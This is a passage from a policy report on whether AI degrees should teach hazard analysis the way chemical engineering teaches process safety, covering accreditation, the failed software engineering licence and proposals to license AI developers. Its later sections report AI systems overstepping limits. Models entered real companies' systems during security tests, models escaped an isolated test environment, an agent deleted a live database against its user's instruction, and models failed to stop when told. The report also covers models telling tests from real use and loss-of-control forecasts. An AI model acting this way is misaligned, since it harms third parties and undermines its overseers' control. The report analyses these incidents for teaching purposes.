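Coverage can still be shallow. Ford and colleagues asked departments how well they expected students to understand ten process safety skills and nine topics in managing risk. Departments with a required course expected more than those that only spread the material across other courses, which surprised the researchers because either kind of department could have set the same targets. Departments expected students to know the most about identifying and analysing hazards and the least about codes and standards. Thirty-seven percent of departments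 required none of the 36 available SAChE modules. The survey relied on teachers' descriptions of their own curriculum and did not test students.

Working engineers were more negative in a 2021 reader survey by AIChE's magazine, *Chemical Engineering Progress*. Seventy-seven percent felt their undergraduate education in process safety had been inadequate, and 40 percent said they had received none. The survey did not separate recent graduates from those who had finished decades earlier, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the 2011 rule. It does show how slowly a degree requirement changes a workforce, since most people in a profession studied under older rules.

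### What one department built

At the University of California, Davis, extensive teaching on process safety has grown out of a single accreditation clause that seems to require little. After the 2011 rule, process safety took up a substantial part of one required fourth-year design course. It now appears in three required courses and an elective, according to *Establishing Process Safety Culture in the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* (White, 2026). White teaches in the department and leads its accreditation work.

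Students first study safety in their first term, in a short course on the profession. The course covers the 1984 Bhopal disaster, the Deepwater Horizon blowout and a 2012 fire at the Chevron refinery in Richmond, not far from Davis. Each student then picks another accident and writes an essay on which safeguards failed, what might have prevented it, and whether anyone broke AIChE's code of ethics.

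Students learn the technical methods in the fourth year. A course on process design spends three of its seventeen lectures on safety, requires three SAChE modules, and has students carry out a small HAZOP on one piece of equipment. In the capstone they do another, usually on what the instructor considers the most dangerous part of their design. Halfway through the project, while they can still change the design, teams must explain in a progress report how they have reduced hazards. Health and safety count for 10 percent of the mark for the final report. About half of the students also take the elective, where T2 is one of the case studies.

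White reports marks from two successive years of each required course, and most students met expectations. The most informative results came from the HAZOP exercise, in which only about 66 percent of students in the first year adequately described the consequences of a fault and what to do about it, compared with more than 95 percent in the second. On an identical exam question about safety, the average score rose from 64 to 85 percent. White suggests the results differed because most of the weaker class had spent its first year studying remotely during the pandemic, and because the stronger class had already faced similar questions in a midterm exam.

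These results show that students can learn to carry out a simple HAZOP, and that practice probably helps. They cannot show how much the new courses added, because there are no marks from before the changes and no comparison group. Some of the measures also barely separate strong work from weak. For example, every design team in both years of data met expectations on safety in its final report.

According to the paper, White had little exposure to process safety before joining the department in 2015 and learned much of it at a training camp at the Richmond refinery the following year. A Chevron engineer gave guest lectures, and another engineer from industry taught the first version of the elective. The rule gave the department a reason to teach the subject, but industry supplied much of the expertise, and AIChE supplied free modules. An AI department facing a similar rule would need companies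 willing to lend it people who could teach the methods.

### What AI degrees require without a rule

American universities have opened AI degrees faster than ABET has written criteria for them. Muzny and colleagues searched the websites of 569 institutions, which produced 86 percent of American computer science graduates in 2023. Their software found candidate pages and a language model sorted them. About a third of the links first identified this way were wrong, so people checked the links and then the label on every programme. They counted 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April.

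The researchers could find complete requirements for 66 of the majors and for 87 AI minors, which are smaller sets of courses taken alongside another degree. Of these, 25 majors (37.9 percent) and 21 minors (24.1 percent) required a course in AI ethics, while 92 percent of the majors required a general AI course and 77 percent required one in machine learning. Ethics was required about as often as deep learning or natural language processing.

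That is a higher share than chemical engineering had for process safety before its accreditation rule, and about the same as it had in 2014. This suggests that a new field can adopt courses on the consequences of its work before an accreditor requires them. The comparison is loose, because Muzny and colleagues read published requirements while the chemical engineering surveys relied on voluntary responses. More importantly, AI ethics and process safety are different subjects. A student can pass a good ethics course on privacy, copyright and fairness without ever analysing how a system might fail.

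ABET's new criteria would cover only part of this teaching, because they apply to degrees with AI, ML or a similar term in the title. The most common kind of AI programme that Muzny and colleagues found, with 118 examples, was the concentration, a group of AI courses inside another degree, usually computer science. A computer science degree with an AI concentration is still assessed under the computer science criteria. More than half of the institutions had no AI programme, though many teach AI in elective courses.

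An AI major that sought accreditation should seldom fall short on credits. On a scale of 120 credits, the average major required about 18 in named AI courses, 10 in AI electives and 19 in other computing courses. Together these exceed the minimum of 42 credits of "AI and computing coursework" in ABET's July text. Majors might not need to add an ethics course either, because the criteria list topics, not courses. The 41 majors without a compulsory ethics course could cover secure, ethical and responsible AI in an existing course. Some may already do so, which a count of compulsory ethics courses would not show.

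Course titles can also mislead in the other direction. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 36 programmes taught about one source of failure in medical AI, the way people collect and record data. One widely used algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because its designers had used the cost of past care as a measure of illness, and patients with poorer access to care had cost less. Of the 36 programmes, 29 covered ethics, but only 8 taught where data come from or how their limits affect a model, and none of those 8 was among the seven master's degrees.

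The researchers relied on what universities advertise, and some teachers may cover the subject without advertising it. The sample was also not random, and a broader definition that included data management would raise the count to 11. Even so, 22 of the 29 programmes that taught ethics did not mention the origins of data as the researchers defined them. An accreditor that required only "ethics" would therefore have missed a large gap in teaching about the hazards of medical data.

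*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) points to a similar problem in six courses, based on their syllabuses, objectives and assignments. All six discussed harms such as bias and surveillance, because the study only included courses that did. They differed in how they connected the harm to the technology. Courses with strong technical content tended to explain how a harm arises but spent less time on how organisations should deal with it. Courses with stronger social criticism often did not explain how the harm arises. Few of the courses tested whether students could do anything about these harms.

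The best connections between a system and its harms came in projects and case studies where students had to deal with both in the same assignment. The HAZOP in the Davis capstone works the same way, with students looking for dangers in a plant they designed themselves. A few health AI courses come close, including one at MIT where students work alongside intensive care clinicians to learn how data gets into a patient's record.

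## Licences and protected titles in engineering, software and medicine

Accreditation matters most where people need an accredited degree to get a licence. ML developers need no licence. This separates their field less clearly from chemical engineering than from medicine, where licensing matters much more. The United States has already tried licensing people who write software.

### The licence for software engineers

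Every American state licenses engineers, who may then call themselves Professional Engineers. Applicants usually need an accredited engineering degree, a pass in a general exam (the Fundamentals of Engineering), about four years of experience, and a pass in a second exam on their own branch, the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE). In June 1998 Texas became the first state to treat software engineering as one of those branches. No PE exam in software existed yet, so the Texas board granted licences based on experience. According to *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012), it licensed a first software engineer and then more than 60 others this way. Wittliff was president of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which campaigned for an exam.

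Texas had asked the main computing societies to help it set standards for an exam. The ACM's council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too involved in licensing. Some of the ACM's advisers had hoped that a licence would help a young field mature, but most feared that the ACM's support would persuade the public that engineers already knew how to make software safe.

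An ACM task force on software whose failure can kill people unanimously rejected licensing software engineers under the existing system. Its two chairs explained its reasoning in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002). Leveson is the system safety pioneer whose lessons Dobbe later applied to AI, so the task force took software accidents seriously.

One reason was the industrial exemption, a rule in nearly all states that lets engineers employed by a company work without a licence. A licensing law would therefore have covered consultants and teachers but not the company employees who write almost all safety-critical software.

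The task force also doubted that anyone could write a suitable exam. There was no agreed body of knowledge about safety-critical systems, and an IEEE committee compiling the essentials of software engineering had deliberately left the subject out. The examiners had moved to multiple-choice questions after candidates brought legal challenges over subjective marking, and Knight and Leveson thought such questions were unlikely to measure skill in building safe software. They also pointed out that most states license people only as a "Professional Engineer" and leave them to judge which work they are competent to do.

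The task force listed textbooks, recommended curricula and "perhaps accreditation" among the alternatives that it thought might work better than licences. Some well-informed critics of licensing therefore thought safety education could go ahead without licences.

Kennedy and Vardi (2002), two computer scientists at Rice University, argued in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that licensing could change what universities taught even if few people wanted a licence. In Texas, graduates of unaccredited departments would find it extremely difficult to get one. Students would want to keep that option open, so universities would have to seek accreditation, which would give outside evaluators control over the curriculum. Kennedy and Vardi expected this control to stifle new courses, though advocates of compulsory safety teaching might welcome it.

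After four years, they reported that licensing had had practically no effect in Texas, good or bad. No student had asked them about licences or accreditation, and former students told them that licensing was basically invisible in the state's software companies. The evidence comes from a single university and from two people who had opposed the licence from the start. But they had predicted harm, so their report that it had not happened is more believable.

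Supporters then tried to create a national exam. From 2007, NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies worked on it with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams that state boards use. NCEES required letters of support from ten state boards before it would develop the exam. Before candidates first sat it in April 2013, Wittliff predicted that it would give thousands of software engineers a path to a licence.

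The exam had 81 candidates in total across its first five annual sittings. Another 19 registered for the sixth, in April 2018, and NCEES announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019.

When an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, NCEES's rules require a review but do not automatically end the exam. The nuclear engineering exam still runs, although it had just 13 first-time candidates in the year to September 2025, according to NCEES's annual statistics, *Squared* (2026). The committee that reviewed the software exam also considered whether candidate numbers might grow, and recommended ending it.

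### Why so few people took the exam

Many software engineers could not easily pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam, the general exam that came first. When Knight and Leveson described it, the morning paper covered chemistry, fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and the mechanics of materials, which computer science students seldom study. Candidates could choose their own branch of engineering for the afternoon paper, but a branch needed at least 100 accredited departments to get its own version, and Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited software engineering degree in the country.

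Some practitioners had no technical degree. Even the alternative routes to a licence were open only to people with a closely related degree (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2013). After NCEES decided to end the software exam, Collins, an engineering dean who sat on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, acknowledged that the FE exam had been an obstacle and advised software engineers who could pass it to take the PE exam in computer engineering instead. In the year to September 2025, NCEES counted only 21 first-time candidates for that exam.

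The law also gave software engineers little reason to take the licensing exam. The consortium behind the exam had decided not to challenge the industrial exemption, so most potential candidates could keep working without a licence. In NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the NCEES official in charge of exams said it was hard to attract candidates if state boards did not regulate the field. Laplante (2014), in *Licensing professional software engineers*, supported the licence but conceded that the boards, made up mostly of civil engineers, needed help to understand software and to decide which exemptions should apply to it.

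The exemption cannot be the whole explanation, because it also covers many chemical engineers. In 2017, when both exams ran once a year, NSPE reported 15 first-time candidates in software and 317 in chemical engineering. A chemical engineering degree prepares students for the FE exam, and some jobs in chemical engineering require a licence. Software engineers mostly had neither that preparation nor that incentive. An ML licence added to the same system would probably fail for the same reasons.

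### Licensing in chemical engineering

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) encourages its members to get a licence. According to its magazine (AIChE, 2013), engineers often need one to work in government, consult or appear as an expert witness, and many employers in the Middle East ask for an American licence as proof of competence. But the magazine acknowledged that many engineering jobs do not require a licence, especially in large companies.

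In April 2014 AIChE supported the industrial exemption. It argued that a company with proper insurance and sound safety procedures has enough at stake in its own operations to protect its workers and the public (AIChE, 2014). It also objected to the cost of licensing. States have different rules, including on continuing education, so an engineer who works in several states may need several licences, and AIChE saw no public benefit in requiring them. It said it would reconsider if the great majority of state boards made it easier to use a licence from one state in another.

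NSPE (2014), by contrast, wanted states to phase out the exemption and to license every engineer in charge of work that could affect public safety.

The T2 explosion counts against AIChE's argument, because the owners had every reason to prevent it but probably did not know of the danger. AIChE could reply that it supports the exemption only where there are safeguards that T2 lacked. But self-interest protects people only from dangers they recognise, which is a reason to teach safety whether or not engineers need licences. AIChE's reasoning is also weaker for ML, where the harm often falls on outsiders.

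The share of chemical engineers who hold a licence is uncertain, partly because most states' licences do not name a branch of engineering. According to a study quoted by IEEE EMBS, the IEEE's biomedical engineering society, around 80 percent of all American engineers never pursue a licence. Knight and Leveson reported that the share with a licence in 2001 ranged from about 10 percent in electrical engineering to about 40 percent in civil engineering, but they gave no separate figure for chemical engineers. The summary of a talk at AIChE's *I'm a Chemical Engineer. Why Should I Become a PE?* (2013) says only that "relatively few" practising chemical engineers consider getting one.

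Exam entries give a better idea of how the branches compare. The table shows the number of first-time candidates in the year to September 2025, with all the PE exams in each branch added together.

| Branch | FE exam | PE exam | PE entries as a share of FE entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 16,639 | 13,216 | 79% |
| Electrical and computer | 5,882 | 2,825 | 48% |
| Mechanical | 11,552 | 3,440 | 30% |
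| Chemical | 1,873 | 451 | 24% |

Candidates take the two exams years apart, so the percentages compare different groups of people and don't show the chance that a given candidate will get a licence. They also exclude everyone who never takes the FE exam. Still, chemical engineering has the lowest ratio of the four, which fits the impression that most chemical engineers work without a licence.

The exams did not put much pressure on engineers to learn safety either. In 2013 the PE exam in chemical engineering had 80 questions in six areas, from heat transfer to plant design and operations. None of the areas was safety, though some questions on plant operations may have touched on it. From 2014 the FE exam for chemical engineers listed "Safety, Health, Environmental" as one of 16 subjects. ABET's clause on process hazards, by contrast, covers every student on an accredited degree, whether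 or not they take a licensing exam.

Kennedy and Vardi's argument could still support the licence. Chemical engineering departments may stay accredited partly because students want the option of getting a licence later, even if most never do. Of the 451 first-time takers of the chemical PE exam, 386 had accredited engineering degrees, so accreditation is clearly still the normal route. But the option of getting a licence had no visible effect on software students in Texas. If it matters in chemical engineering, that is probably because employers and universities there already valued accreditation for other reasons.

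### Licensing in medicine

Medicine has no industrial exemption. A doctor employed by a large hospital needs a licence, as does one in private practice, even if the hospital is well insured. Nearly everyone who wants to practise must therefore pass the licensing exams, so medical schools have to prepare students for them.

The topic outline for the United States Medical Licensing Examination includes systems-based practice and patient safety, and candidates may have to answer questions on how errors in medication and patient handovers occur and how to prevent them. These topics are a small part of a very large syllabus, but ML has no compulsory exam that covers even this much about safety.

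ML has no licence, which is a serious objection to using medicine as its model, at least for the parts of medical training that depend on exams. The objection is weak for chemical engineering, because safety became a required part of the degree even though most graduates could work without a licence.

### Protected titles

A state can also restrict who uses a job title. The Texas Engineering Practice Act defines an "engineer" as a person licensed to practise engineering in the state. Rice University therefore renamed its "software engineering" course "software construction". Kennedy and Vardi reported no other effect of licensing at the university.

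The engineering regulator in Alberta, Canada, went to court to stop Jobber, a software company, from calling unlicensed employees "software engineers". In November 2023 a judge ruled for the company, finding that these employees were not practising engineering as the law defined it and that their titles were unlikely to mislead or endanger the public. The province soon amended its law so that people in software could use the title without a licence.

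Even if the regulator had won, Jobber's employees could have called themselves "developers" and kept writing the same software. A protected title affects training only if people want the title enough to qualify for it, or if clients and employers insist on it. Many people who build ML systems already call themselves data scientists or researchers, so restricting the word "engineer" would give them little reason to study anything new.

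### Proposals to license AI developers

Interest in licences continues despite their poor record in software. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, argued in the *Washington University Law Review* that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need one. Sharma had made a shorter case in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023). Under Sharma's proposal, a federal board would decide who counts as an AI engineer, set the qualifications, help write binding technical and ethical standards, and punish people who broke them. Academic research and open-source work would not need a licence.

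The licence would be compulsory for commercial work, so company employees could not ignore it as they ignored the software exam. It would probably also affect degrees. Sharma wants AI programmes to require courses on the technology's risks, and complained that very few made safety, security or ethics compulsory. That complaint is now too pessimistic about ethics, since Muzny and colleagues found an ethics requirement in 38 percent of AI majors in 2026.

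The exemption for open-source work is harder to defend. Sharma compares open-source developers to medical researchers, who are not treating patients when they work in a laboratory. But anyone can download an open model and use it the same day, whereas a new drug must go through trials before doctors can prescribe it.

Much of the proposal depends on malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The jury in an ordinary negligence case decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in a malpractice case it has to compare the defendant's conduct with what competent members of the profession customarily do, as described by expert witnesses. Knight and Leveson reported in 2002 that American courts had consistently refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers, because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Sharma agrees that courts would want a licence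 first, and considers this a reason to create one.

Sharma expects the threat of lawsuits to make engineers careful. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and so would have a financial reason not to push them to cut corners. Knight and Leveson foresaw similar consequences and disliked them. Insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year, and they feared that juries and insurers, who are not engineers, would decide what good engineering was.

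Large teams make it difficult to say whose negligence caused a failure. Sharma draws an answer from the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who put a seal on the final design was responsible for every part of it. In an AI company, the person who gave final approval could be responsible for everything from the training data to the testing. This would address Mittelstadt's worry that nobody is accountable for a system built by many people. But in construction, only the person who authorises the design needs a licence. If AI companies also adopted this rule, most developers would not need to qualify, and licensing would do little for their education.

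It is also unclear what standards a court would apply. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) notes that scholars who want AI developers to have special duties to the public disagree about what those duties are. Choi would therefore begin with strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Courts could later apply the malpractice standard to decisions that require professional judgment and on which experts have no consensus.

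A malpractice standard can also protect developers. The profession sets that standard, according to the online legal journal Jotwell's review of Choi's article. If hardly anyone in the field analysed hazards before releasing a product, a developer who had not done so either might have a good defence. Sharma would avoid this by having the profession write demanding standards, and thinks the field's immaturity makes it more urgent to start. The ACM's council rejected much the same argument in 1999. The two sides still disagree about whether licensing can create professional knowledge or has to come after it.

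Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards have too few staff and too little money to monitor doctors closely, and that doctors have used their control of the boards to keep competitors out. Sharma would give an AI board more resources and as many lay members as practitioners, and might leave enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These changes would make discipline more credible, but medical licensing influences training mainly by controlling who may enter the profession, which it can do even when discipline is weak.

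### Licences as protection for developers

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, want a licence for a different purpose, to let developers refuse unethical work. They describe a team that discovers its hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the problem would make the tool perform worse, and when the developers complain, managers ignore them or threaten to replace them. Society would be better off if every developer refused to continue, but a developer who refuses alone may lose their job and achieve nothing.

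With a compulsory licence, a company would gain little by firing a developer who objected, because any replacement would have to follow the same professional code and could lose their licence for breaking it. Strümke and colleagues take medicine as their model and would require the licence for all work on medium- and high-risk systems. Under their proposal, national associations would maintain the code and keep registers of developers.

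The protection fails if the company can avoid the licence requirement. It could move the work to a country without the licence, or claim that the system was low-risk and the staff were not AI developers. Strümke and colleagues recognise that nobody has settled who counts as an AI developer, and admit that professional codes may have less effect than they hope. They also concede that the medical system is not foolproof and that doctors, too, can face retaliation for objecting.

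This licence would not necessarily lead to more teaching either. Strümke and colleagues suggest that once a code existed, developers could learn and follow it instead of each taking formal training in ethical methods. Knowing the code might be enough to recognise a forbidden use, such as an unlawful surveillance system, but it would not help a developer discover that a system built with good intentions was dangerous. Developers have to notice a hazard before they can refuse to build the system, so a right to refuse is more useful to those who have learned how to look for hazards.

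### Licensing AI systems instead of people

More recently, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues argued in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that the United States should license generative AI systems used in medicine much as it licenses clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration's existing process suits a tool from one manufacturer that does one narrow job. But a generative system may answer many kinds of question, and one company may have built the underlying model while another adapted it.

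Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how the scheme would follow the stages of a doctor's career. A system would first have to pass tests of defined skills, like board exams, and then work under supervision at approved hospitals, like a resident. Its licence would specify which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much independence. The system would take updated tests every year, and a board could suspend it or require changes. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm from riskier tasks, while developers would become liable when systems worked more independently on less risky tasks.

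Licensing the system avoids having to decide who is an AI engineer. Nobody would have to study safety to get the licence, though, because the system would take the exams. A company whose product kept failing the exams might hire people who understood clinical hazards, and universities might then teach more about those hazards. Safety education would then spread because of demand from employers, which the licence would only encourage.

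### How realistic a licence is

Emily Hadley, a data scientist at the research institute RTI International, compared nine policies for responsible AI in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). She rated the barriers to licensing or certifying developers as high, the likelihood of voluntary use as low and the potential impact as medium. Someone would have to define the profession and write the standards, and both developers and employers would have to want the credential. She relied heavily on the history of the software licence. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, not measurements, but the exam figures support the low rating for voluntary use.

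Hadley thought that overcoming these barriers would probably take a narrow mandate, limited to particular jobs, products or industries. Sharma's compulsory proposal is much broader, covering all commercial AI, and would need an act of Congress. Hadley recommended that Congress put no effort into licensing and that professional societies take the lead, working with federal agencies on a clear and limited certificate. Strümke and colleagues suggest limiting the licence to riskier systems, which is closer to Hadley's narrow mandate but would still cover people in many industries. The plan for clinical AI is the narrowest of the three and is closer to the pre-release audits that Hadley expected to have a high impact, though Hadley also rated the barriers to those audits as high.

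The engineering boards do not appear to be preparing another attempt. In 2026 NCEES reported that it was developing two new exams, one on surveying public land and one for engineers who design plumbing. The plumbing exam should begin in October 2028.

Hadley also gave policies that support education in responsible AI a medium score for barriers, voluntary use and impact. By that estimate, better teaching would do about as much good as licensing developers and would be easier to achieve.

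## Whether machine learning hazards are settled enough to teach

The ACM task force that rejected a licence for software engineers doubted that anyone could write the exam, because experts had no agreed body of knowledge about safety-critical software. Critics raise a similar doubt about ML safety courses. A chemical engineering lecturer can teach from a federal regulation that lists dangerous substances by name, with quantities and required procedures. If ML specialists still disagree about the dangers, an ML lecturer may have little to teach except opinions, some of which will be out of date before the students graduate.

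### The chemical list and its gap

The US process safety standard dates from 1992. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, began work on it after the 1984 toxic release at Bhopal, India, which quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people. The standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies mainly to processes that involve a listed chemical at or above a set quantity. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives* sets the threshold at 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, 1,000 for allyl chloride and 150 for acrolein. A separate clause covers large stocks of flammable gases and liquids.

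A company whose process falls under the standard must write down safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and work out what would happen if the process went outside them. It must also analyse the hazards by HAZOP, fault tree, checklist or another accepted method. The team doing the analysis must include an employee who knows the process and someone who knows the method, and the company must update the analysis at least every five years. These hazards are fully codified, because the law identifies them and engineers agree on ways to manage them.

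Reactive hazards are hard to capture in a list of chemicals, because whether a chemical reacts violently can depend on its temperature, quantity, impurities and what it touches. OSHA took the reactive chemicals on its list from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association guide that rated substances from 0 to 4 for instability. The association had designed these ratings for emergency crews, and they covered how a substance behaved by itself or with water, but not with other chemicals or at unusual temperatures and pressures. Only 38 of the 137 chemicals on OSHA's list counted as highly reactive.

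The Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) measured the gap by examining 167 serious American incidents from January 1980 to June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Forty-eight of them killed 108 people in total. More than half of the incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's standard nor the Environmental Protection Agency's similar rule covered. About 60 percent involved chemicals that the fire association had not rated or had rated 0, and only 10 percent involved chemicals rated 3 or 4. Incompatible chemicals accounted for 36 percent of the incidents, and runaway reactions, the kind that destroyed T2, for another 35 percent.

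Hydroxylamine, one of the omitted chemicals, exploded near Allentown, Pennsylvania, in 1999 and killed five people. The Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Data* (2003) notes that one of the dead was a member of the public and that the environmental rule did not cover the chemical.

The Board's figures are rough because no database tracked reactive incidents and causes were on record for only about a fifth of the 167. More than 60 percent of that fifth, perhaps 20 incidents, involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards. But the Board found that published literature already described the hazard in over 90 percent of all 167 incidents. Computer programs for checking chemical compatibility also existed, but the companies the Board surveyed generally did not use them.

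The Board concluded that a list of chemicals was an inadequate basis for regulating reactive hazards, and asked OSHA to also cover dangerous combinations and conditions. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* reports that OSHA's head indicated the agency would refuse and would rely instead on employers' general legal duty to keep workplaces safe. In August 2026, OSHA's standard still applied only to listed chemicals and flammable materials. ABET's clause for chemical engineering degrees names no chemicals, so it can cover hazards that the federal list leaves out.

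### Medicine's disputed count

Medicine began teaching patient safety when its own data on harm were uncertain. The upper estimate of deaths in *To Err Is Human* was more than twice the lower, although the injury rates in the two hospital studies behind it differed by a factor of only about 1.3. The rest of the gap must come from differences in how often reviewers judged injuries to be fatal and caused by error.

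A reviewer working from a patient's records has to judge whether the treatment or the disease did the harm, and whether better care would have prevented it. Both are hard to judge, partly because a very sick patient might have died anyway.

A hospital can still teach trainees how to investigate an incident. Trainees can trace how a patient came to receive the wrong drug without knowing how many such errors happen nationally.

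### ML harms already on record

Some machine learning hazards are speculative, but many have already hurt people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, puts the monitor's totals at about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026.

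These totals come from news coverage that software sorts and groups, so they may rise because journalists have become more interested, and they may count some events twice. Two entries from August 2026 appear to describe the same case, in which a Meta model got into another company's systems during a security test. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered the other company's internal systems, and classes this as harm to property. Nobody could calculate an accident rate from such records. Chemical engineers also had no reliable rate for reactive accidents, but they could still learn from individual explosions.

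Individual ML cases can be just as instructive. In July 2025 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform that ran the agent then separated development databases from live ones. The medical algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs is an equally clear case, in which a badly chosen training target led to discrimination.

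Other recorded harms are harder to remedy. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and gain access to accounts, information or money. The World Internet Conference considers the evidence of fraud and cyberattacks strong, but says methods for detecting fake content and tracing its source remain unreliable. A course could teach the hazard with confidence while acknowledging that no dependable defence exists.

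### The 2026 testing incidents

Some of the best-documented cases come from AI companies' own tests. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises in which they were supposed to break into a fictional target. An outside company, Irregular, had set up the exercises for all three developers, and the models had internet access by mistake.

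*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's case involved three companies in May. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model stopped when it detected that it had reached real companies. Meta confirmed its own incident in August, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure, in which models escaped from an isolated test environment on their own.

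Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes what the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models.

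By September Anthropic had changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it conflicted with what the developers intended. It had found a fourth incident, and further analysis of the first three suggested that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done, but its tests before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

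It is fairly clear what happened in these cases, but the explanation may still change. Anthropic, which had the best access to the evidence, changed its account within two months, and the independent evaluation group METR has also agreed to investigate. A lecturer can still teach the incidents, much as chemical engineers teach accidents whose causes investigators still debate.

The remedies were also fairly conventional. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In Osmonbekov (2026), *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Katie Moussouris, the founder of a computer security company, was surprised that companies with so much experience of testing agents had not anticipated the problem or monitored the models in real time.

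### Laboratory failures and forecast catastrophes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of what specialists agree on. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The contributors describe the evidence as uneven. The table lists the main evidence and remaining uncertainty for each of the report's eight risks.

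| Risk | Main evidence | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and other criminal content | Well-documented harm | How common and how severe it is |
| Influence and manipulation | Experiments in which AI content changed beliefs as well as human writing did, and some real use | Whether use will spread as systems improve |
| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
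| Biological and chemical weapons | Systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far material obstacles still stop would-be attackers |
| Unreliable systems | Known failures, such as invented facts and faulty code | How to make systems reliable enough for high-stakes work |
| Loss of control | Laboratory findings, such as models that can tell a test from real use | Likelihood, nature and timing |
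| Labour market | No effect on overall employment in early studies, but declines among young workers in exposed jobs | The size of future effects, on which economists disagree |
| Human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking | How widely the early findings apply |

Laboratory failures fall between recorded harm and speculation. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin, and the two had looked the same during training. In another experiment, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

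Researchers observed these failures directly, and a class could probably repeat a simple version of the coin experiment. It is harder to say how often such failures happen in deployed systems. The World Internet Conference cites tests in which some models exceeded their permissions or did not stop when a person told them to, but those tests also took place in simulated settings.

Catastrophic loss of control is still a forecast. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, and that there was not enough evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen so far would grow into such a risk.

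Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so it does not cover the testing incidents. Those incidents were not loss of control in this sense, because the models kept to the tasks they had been given. They do support another of the contributors' concerns, that tests before release could miss dangerous behaviour. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference still held that the likelihood of catastrophe was uncertain and that the evidence for it came mainly from capability tests and expert judgment.

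A lecturer can therefore explain the argument for loss of control and the evidence on each step, but cannot mark a student's estimate of its probability as right or wrong. For most of the other risks in the table, specialists agree that the hazard exists but disagree about its size.

### How much the lists change

A course based on a list of hazards would soon be out of date if specialists rewrote the list every year. The subjects in the International AI Safety Report changed considerably between its two editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. At least four subjects from the first edition have no section among the eight risks in the second: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

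The contributors dropped these subjects because they narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a United Nations panel. The harms had not turned out to be doubtful, and the evidence for bias is better than the evidence for loss of control, which stayed on the list. A lecturer who copied the new list would remove discrimination from the syllabus for no scientific reason.

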